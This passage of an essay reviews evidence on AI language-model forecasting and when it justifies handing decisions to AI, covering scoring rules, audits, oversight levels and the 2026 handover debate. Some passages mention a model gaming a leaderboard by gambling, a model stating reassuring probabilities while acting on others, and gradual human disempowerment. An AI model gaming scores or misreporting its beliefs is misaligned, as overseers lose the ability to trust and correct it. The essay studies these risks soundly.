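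Evidence on longer horizons is thinner and less encouraging. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) compares two models trained on stock outcomes with GLM-5.3, a general model without that training. The larger trained model beat GLM-5.3 on short horizons (56.4 to 48.9, where higher is better) but did worse on long ones (52.3 to 57.4). The models also differ in ways other than training, so the training may not explain the reversal.

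Even in short-lived markets, whether models or markets forecast better can depend on how far off the event is. According to *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), some language models beat market prices when an event was further off, but markets did better in the last hours because their prices reflected breaking news faster.

### Growth that suddenly stops

The clearest evidence that skill at short-range forecasts may not carry over to longer ones comes from *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026). The researchers gave up to 29 models the opening weeks of measles outbreaks in US states between 1928 and 1962 and asked for a range of possible later case numbers. Models with higher scores on general AI benchmarks tended to forecast better two weeks ahead (rank correlation 0.64) but worse twenty weeks ahead (−0.41).

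Cases in an outbreak grow faster and faster, then fall. The more capable models followed the growth more closely and raised their high-end estimates to match, so those estimates were far too high once cases fell. Merrill and colleagues tested this explanation with artificial data. The more capable models again did worse than the less capable ones on simulated epidemics, but they did better on series that grew in a straight line and then crashed.

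Yes-or-no questions can miss this failure entirely. Suppose two models both forecast a 90% chance that an outbreak will pass 500 cases, and it reaches 1,000. Their Brier scores are identical, even if one model's forecast ranges up to 3,000 cases and the other's up to 300,000. Merrill and colleagues exposed the difference with a score that in effect applies the Brier score at every possible threshold. Most contests between people and language models use only or mainly yes-or-no questions.

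The effect may be smaller in practice, because the models in the main test saw only numbers without context. When the researchers told the models that the figures described a communicable disease, the 20-week correlation for a matched set of models weakened from −0.50 to −0.08. But context did not help with hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that Brazil's inflation in the 1980s might stabilise, then extended the trend anyway and gave a median forecast about seven million times too high. The study can't show whether the stronger models released since then have the same fault.

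### Checking answers for consistency

Researchers can check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent without knowing the outcomes. The chances of an event and of its opposite must add up to 100%, and two events together can't be likelier than either alone. If a forecaster gives 60% to both an event and its opposite, a trader could sell the forecaster two contracts for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the event happens and the other paying $1 if it doesn't. The trader would collect $1.20, pay out $1 whatever happened, and keep 20 cents. This guaranteed profit measures the inconsistency.

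Forecasts over different time spans can be checked in a similar way. If an event has risk *f* in each period and the periods are independent, its risk over *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A forecaster who puts a steady risk at 20% over five years should put it at 36% over ten and 67% over 25.

Chandak and colleagues used consistency checks on questions about events as late as 2028. Their training improved the model's results by 44% on measures based on the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting inconsistent forecasts. They cite earlier work by Paleka and colleagues in which more consistent models also forecast much better. But more capable models may be better at both, so making a model more consistent would not necessarily make it more accurate.

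A set of forecasts can be consistent and all wrong. Someone who believes that a war has a 10% chance of starting each year should, to be consistent, give it 41% over five years, 65% over ten and 93% over 25. If the true risk is 1% a year, the right answers are 5%, 10% and 22%. A forecaster who knows nothing and always answers 50% also passes the simplest consistency check, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

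Consistency can make a bad forecast worse. Tetlock and colleagues describe people who start too high but barely raise their estimates for longer periods, giving, say, 50%, 60% and 60%. A consistent forecaster who also started at 50% would give 75% and 97% for the longer periods, and would score worse if the event never happened. Consistency checks can expose some errors before the outcome is known, but passing them is weak evidence of accuracy.

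### Predicting other people's forecasts

In reciprocal scoring, organisers put forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each member according to how closely they predict the other group's median forecast. A forecaster who thinks the other group is careful and well informed has a good reason to work out what the evidence supports, since the other group is probably doing the same.

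Reciprocal scoring can be used on questions that never resolve, but it can't correct an error that both groups share. On the Olympiad question, it would have paid more to the less accurate of two hypothetical superforecasters. Suppose one gave AI a 60% chance of a gold medal and the other gave 2.3%, the superforecasters' actual figure. Measured against the domain experts' forecast of 8.6%, their squared errors would be 0.26 and 0.004. Measured against the real outcome, in which AI won gold, they would be 0.16 and 0.95.

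Forecasters may also learn to predict the other group's biases. Someone who knows the other group is too cautious earns more by copying that caution than by being right. Language models trained on much the same text pose a further problem, because they may predict each other easily without knowing anything about the future.

### Intermediate indicators

A third substitute is to score a long-range forecast on earlier signs of the outcome. *Save 2050* (2026) proposes a forecasting platform that would work like a futures market, where traders settle gains and losses daily instead of waiting for delivery. The platform would periodically score predictions about 2050 against intermediate indicators and later forecasters' views. For example, a prediction about carbon capture in 2050 could earn an interim score based on the amount captured in 2030.

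Such a platform would first need questions that anyone can score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that imprecise wording is often a bigger problem for long-range forecasts than for short-range ones. According to Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Tetlock told a panel in June that a phrase such as "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%. *Save 2050* proposes using language models to rewrite vague predictions with dates, measures and sources, but reports no test results.

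Scoring people against later forecasters rewards them for predicting opinion, as ForecastBench's original scoring of unresolved market questions did. Physical indicators avoid that problem but can mislead. In the measles study, choosing the more capable models for their better results at two weeks would have meant choosing the ones that tended to do worse at 20 weeks. Merrill and colleagues could discover this because all 1,339 outbreaks in their data had ended. An indicator can't be tested this way for a kind of event that has never run its course, because there are no finished cases.

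## When do the results justify handing a judgment call to an AI system?

The contest results justify letting an AI system make a judgment call when the same kind of call comes up often, outcomes show who was right, people can undo mistakes, and someone has already decided how serious each kind of mistake is. Few slow, one-off decisions meet those conditions. For the rest, the results support using the system's forecast as advice at most.

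The argument for delegating more than that has four premises:

- Models forecast as well as good human forecasters on scored questions.
- The call at hand resembles those questions.
- An error costs no more when a model makes it than when a person does.
- A model is cheaper, faster and more consistent.

If all four are true, requiring a human decision costs money and gains nothing. But the evidence for them is uneven, and the argument is also incomplete, because making a decision takes more than a forecast.

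### Do models match good forecasters?

This premise has the most support. In 2026, teams of bots nearly tied with professional forecasters in live tournaments, and the best systems probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. The evidence is weaker for specialised subjects such as clinical trials.

The case for delegation depends on how the model compares with the person who would otherwise make the call. That person is rarely a superforecaster, so the model doesn't usually need to match one. The 137 cancer specialists who forecast trials in their own field did worse, on average, than a constant forecast of 50%. A model with modest skill could improve on judgments like those.

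### Does the call resemble the scored questions?

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, saw little evidence that doing well on forecasting benchmarks produces skill that generalises. Question sites favour topics that competitive forecasters enjoy, and a backtest can use only questions that have already resolved. Later training experiments improved forecasts on new short-range questions, but there is still little evidence on long-range ones. Harvard Kennedy School reports that at a panel in June 2026, Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute urged researchers to start from the questions policymakers care about. Contests built that way would directly test AI systems on the kinds of judgment policymakers might hand over to them.

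People can be tempted to decide that a question is unusual only after seeing the system's answer. Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked two AI forecasting systems about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. They put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. His movement is campaigning for such a treaty, and he stayed hopeful on the grounds that the question was outside what these systems are good at. He admitted that he had rejected the forecasters the first time they challenged his worldview. Meehl's answer to the broken-leg problem applies here too, which is to count how often people are right when they claim that a case is special.

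The best defence of the premise is that people's skill on questions that are unfamiliar or slow to resolve is just as unproven. Doubt about the model's skill on an unfamiliar question is therefore a reason to prefer a person only if that person knows something relevant that the model doesn't.

### Do a model's errors cost the same as a person's?

A missed diagnosis harms the patient equally whoever missed it, but errors can do more harm overall when many people rely on the same model. Suppose 100 hospitals must each judge whether an epidemic will reach their region, and each has an adviser who is wrong 10% of the time. If the advisers' errors are unrelated, about ten hospitals will be unprepared on average, and the chance that more than 20 will be is less than one in a thousand. If all 100 instead use one model that gives them the same answer and is also wrong 10% of the time, there is a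 10% chance that every hospital will be unprepared. The average number of errors is the same, but when every hospital is unprepared, patients can't go to one that is ready.

Choosing the top-ranked model can favor one that gambles. Paleka and colleagues imagine a model in 2023 forecasting US politics in 2025. It could guess the winner of the 2024 election and base every other forecast on that guess. About half the time the guess would be right, and the model would probably top the leaderboard, ahead of a better calibrated rival. Customers who chose it would get a system that may gamble the same way next time.

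Human experts also make shared errors, since they read the same news and the same polls. If someone notices a flaw in a model, the developer can correct it for every user at once, while a hundred doctors would each have to change their habits.

### Is a model cheaper, faster and more consistent?

Models are clearly cheaper and faster than human forecasters. Alexander asked FutureSearch, a commercial AI forecaster, whether a new project would halve the US rate of respiratory infections by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters for such a question can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. The agreement among the three forecasts is reassuring, but nobody will know before 2040 whether any of them was right.

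The low cost of AI forecasts matters most for the many small questions that nobody would pay a team to study, and much less when the stakes are high. If a mistake would cost $10 million, saving $30,000 on the forecast is worthwhile only if the cheaper forecast raises the chance of a mistake by less than 0.3 percentage points.

There is good evidence that the strongest models are consistent. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave each model 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases drawn from kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf and the results of survey experiments. Some requests asked for a probability and others for a decision. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the answers predicted the rest well, ranking 80% to 95% of pairs correctly. Weaker models were much less predictable. A consistent model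 can still be wrong, and it will then repeat the same mistake in similar cases.

### From a forecast to a decision

Before a forecast can guide a decision, someone has to choose the question, list the options and decide how bad each outcome would be. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) notes that a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs steers the decision whatever the facts are. Judging how bad an outcome would be also depends on personal values. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, give the example of prostate cancer, where a missed case can kill and needless treatment can cause erectile dysfunction. Patients weigh those harms differently, and a forecast can't determine the right weighting for them.

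A decision also requires forecasting what would happen under each option, which is different from forecasting what will happen. Alexander's example is a party choosing between two presidential candidates, Gavin Newsom and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Suppose Newsom would win 95% of the time in an economic crisis and 50% otherwise, while Ocasio-Cortez would win 90% of the time in a crisis and 30% otherwise. Suppose also that the party would nominate her in a crisis and him otherwise. A correct forecast would give the party a 90% chance if it nominates her and 50% if it nominates him, although he is the stronger candidate in both situations.

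Contests rarely test forecasts of how each option would turn out, because usually only one option is tried. When a party nominates one candidate, for example, nobody learns how the other would have done. Randomised experiments are the main exception, since they try every option. GPT-4 tied with pooled human forecasts in predicting the results of survey experiments, and this finding is more relevant to decisions than most tournament results, though only for choices such as which message to send.

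### Why a good score can lead to a bad decision

Suppose an event would cause a $100 loss, which a $10 precaution would prevent. If the event has probability *p*, doing nothing costs $100*p* on average, so acting is cheaper whenever *p* is above 10%. The precaution is therefore worth taking on a forecast of 15% but not on one of 5%.

Forecasts of 5% and 15% both score well if the event does not occur, with Brier scores of 0.0025 and 0.0225. If the true chance is 15%, their expected scores are 0.1375 and 0.1275, and it would typically take about 200 such questions for that gap of 0.01 to reach statistical significance. But people who follow the 5% forecast don't act and pay 15 on average, while people who follow the 15% forecast act and pay 10. Forecasts of 50% and 60% also differ by 0.01 in expected score when the true chance is 50%, but that gap doesn't change what people pay, because they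 would act on either forecast.

Flores and colleagues explain that the Brier score misses this because it averages over every possible threshold. Suppose the loss is 1 and the cost of acting, *c*, can be anything from 0 to 1. If the event does not occur, a forecast of *p* causes a needless precaution at every cost below *p*, and the waste averages *p*²/2. If the event does occur, the forecast causes inaction at every cost above *p*, and the avoidable loss averages (1 − *p*)²/2. Each average is exactly half the Brier score. The score therefore gives cost ratios that a decision maker will never face the same weight as those they might. Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%.

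*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives an example of two perfectly calibrated forecasters with the same Brier score, 0.167, whose ranking reverses when the threshold changes. The table converts the example into average costs, with a loss of 100 if the event occurs and nobody has acted.

| Forecaster | Average cost when acting costs 25 | Average cost when acting costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
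| Gives 0% a sixth of the time, 50% two-thirds of the time and 100% a sixth of the time | 20.8 | 41.7 |
| Gives 21% half the time and 79% half the time | 23.1 | 35.6 |

In tests of real systems, too, better probability scores have not always led to better decisions. In *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026), the model Jev had the best Brier score of five models on two medical benchmarks but ranked fourth on decisions in one of them, partly because it rarely asked for missing information. *Probability Contracts* (2026) tested averaging a model's answers to two versions of the same question, which always improves the expected Brier score over picking one at random. In 3 of 20 combinations of model and cost, averaging still led to costlier decisions.

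Average scores are most misleading when disasters are rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 cases end in disaster, with the same costs of 10 for acting and 100 for an unprevented disaster. A forecaster who gives 1% every time has a Brier score of 0.0099, which looks excellent, but anyone following those forecasts never acts and loses 1,000. A second forecaster gives a 33% chance to 30 cases, including all ten disasters, and 0% to the rest. This forecaster scores 0.0067, and acting on the 30 warnings costs 300. The two scores differ by only about 0.003, but following the first forecaster costs more than three times as much.

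People can set a decision threshold and leave a model to apply it. Smolin and Wilder gave models equivalent instructions in three forms, as a probability threshold, as a statement of how much worse one error is than the other, and as betting odds. The most capable models' decisions stayed highly predictable across all three.

### What changes when nobody checks

Acting on a forecast can make it hard to tell whether the forecast was right. If a city raises its flood barriers after a warning and stays dry, the barriers may have saved it or the warning may have been needless. A system that recommends too many precautions could go uncorrected for years unless someone compares its warnings with measured water levels.

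Unchecked reliance can also grow gradually. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a future in which society depends on AI it cannot understand and veers off "in a sort of strange direction" without anyone intending harm. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI advice changes people's behaviour, which then shapes later AI systems. Its evidence is still limited, because most studies measure people's intentions or self-reported use instead of what they actually delegate.

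Another worry is that when outcomes take a long time to arrive, developers often train models on graders' opinions, for instance by having graders pick the better of two answers. The Bradley-Terry model is a standard way to turn such choices into scores. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) examines how this training affects a model whose probabilities were initially accurate. In its test, a model reads a description of a physical layout and a proposed push, and goes ahead if it puts the risk of a hazard below a fixed threshold. With a 10% threshold, an error that lowers the estimate from 12% to 8% does more damage than one that lowers it from 60% to 40%, because only the first changes the decision.

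The test shows that the distortion can happen, but a few words about a push are very different from advice on foreign policy. SCORE's machine systems are a closer example. Developers built them largely to predict expert opinion about replication, and they could not predict which claims would replicate.

Where outcomes exist, developers can train on them instead of on graders' judgments, as Turtel and colleagues did. Smolin and Wilder found that capable models' stated probabilities are good guides to how they will act, so an auditor could spot a model that gives reassuring numbers and acts on different ones. This check would miss a model that had absorbed its graders' mistakes, because the model would state and act on the same wrong number. Human advisers also have reasons to look right instead of being right. Tetlock told the Harvard panel that high-status experts have little incentive to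 give numerical forecasts, since the best they can do is tie.

### Degrees of delegation

Handing over every decision requires far more trust than handing over one kind. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) builds on a theorem that Dorst and colleagues published in 2021. By that theorem, it is rational to let an agent that shares your values make every decision for you only if you have "total trust" in it, meaning that whenever you learn that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain size, you expect that too. Herrmann and colleagues prove that if the agent's values may differ from yours, handing over every decision requires the two sets of values to be almost perfectly aligned. A good average forecasting score cannot establish total trust or near-perfect alignment.

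Delegating a kind of decision can make sense even when the delegate's values differ somewhat from one's own. In one example, Alice can open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she decides herself, she opens it and makes 2 on average. Bob knows one value that the box does not contain. If he shared Alice's values, his choices would earn her 2.33 on average. But he has a private bias, equally likely to make him value the contents at 4 more or 3 less than she does. With that bias, his choices earn her 1.92, which is less than she makes alone, so she should keep the decision. If his bias were less than half as large, his choices would earn her about 2.17 or more, and she should hand it over.

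In practice, people can delegate to different degrees.

| Degree | How it works | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A person sees the forecast and decides | A scored record in the same field, with forecasts logged before the outcomes |
| Default with override | The system's choice stands unless a person changes it | The same, plus a log showing whether overrides helped |
| Full authority | The system acts without review | All of the above, plus random audits, tests near the decision threshold and a way to reverse calls |

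Using an AI system only for advice requires the least evidence because the person can ignore it. When people can override the system's decisions, a log of its choices and their changes is needed to show whether the overrides make things worse, as they often do when the system is better than the person.

A system's success under supervision is weak evidence that the supervisor can be removed. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) therefore separates an agent's raw success rate from the rate after a reviewer has made corrections. If a system is right 80% of the time and a reviewer fixes half of its errors, the organisation sees 90% accuracy, but would get only 80% without the reviewer. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) likewise warns against treating a system's reported confidence as a measure of trust, and bases the system's authority partly on its record in past checks.

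An AI system should get full authority only after audits of randomly chosen cases, because reviewers who choose cases themselves tend to pick ones that look odd and miss confident mistakes. If an audit of 300 random cases finds no serious error, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 cases without a serious error. A bank screening card payments can collect that many in a day, but a government deciding whether to intervene in a war will never have enough cases. Herrmann and colleagues also note that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. Reversibility helps because it limits the harm from each mistake while the record builds up.

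### Where people draw the line

Mellers and colleagues argued in 2023 that geopolitics is "algorithm-unfriendly" because the data are hard to quantify, comparable cases are hard to find, and a missed forecast can lead to mass casualties. They thought algorithms should help people but that people should keep control. Language models have weakened the point about data, since they can read reports that no formula could use. Tetlock, a co-author, said in June 2026 that AI may soon nearly match or surpass the best human forecasters. The points about comparable cases and casualties still apply.

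Good Judgment also wants people to stay involved, by combining superforecasters with AI. Averaging their forecasts should still help a little, but that doesn't justify giving people a veto. At the Harvard panel, Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, said she wants prediction to take her "up to the point of decision", with a person responsible for what happens next. Forecasting contests can't refute her view because it doesn't depend on who forecasts better.

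Others think refusing to delegate is the worse mistake. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), people who hold this view compare delegating to AI with using self-driving cars, and argue that people should drive much less once statistics show the cars are safer. The argument is strong if the evidence is that good. In the example of 1,000 cases, an organisation that kept the weaker forecaster out of caution would lose an extra 700. But car makers can count crashes over millions of miles, and every trip resembles many others, so the analogy fits card fraud or routine medical screening much better than a decision about war.

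That report set off a public dispute in late November 2026. It said that some employees of Anthropic, which makes Claude, think humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. It also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society, and Altman called for people to keep control of the future.

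Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender free will "absurd." Amodei distinguished AI governing society from AI doing a task such as driving a car or designing a drug, and accused rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) doubts the denial because of Amodei's own writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. On November 30, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

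Part of the argument began with a lecture that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave at Harvard in October. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said the AI industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will take over the running of society, which people accept because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects that even the optimistic versions of this future leave little room for people to govern themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, replies that people already delegate some decisions to AI whenever they let it write software. He thinks most AI leaders know that a full handover is unwanted but have no better plan, and the only better alternative he knows of is not building superintelligence.

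Forecasting contests provide evidence about Amodei's second category, completing a task, and almost none about whether AI should govern. But delegating tasks can affect who governs. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that replacing human work and thought step by step can weaken the means by which people control institutions, such as voting and consumer choice. An organisation could have good evidence for delegating each decision and still end up with nobody who knows how to take those decisions back.
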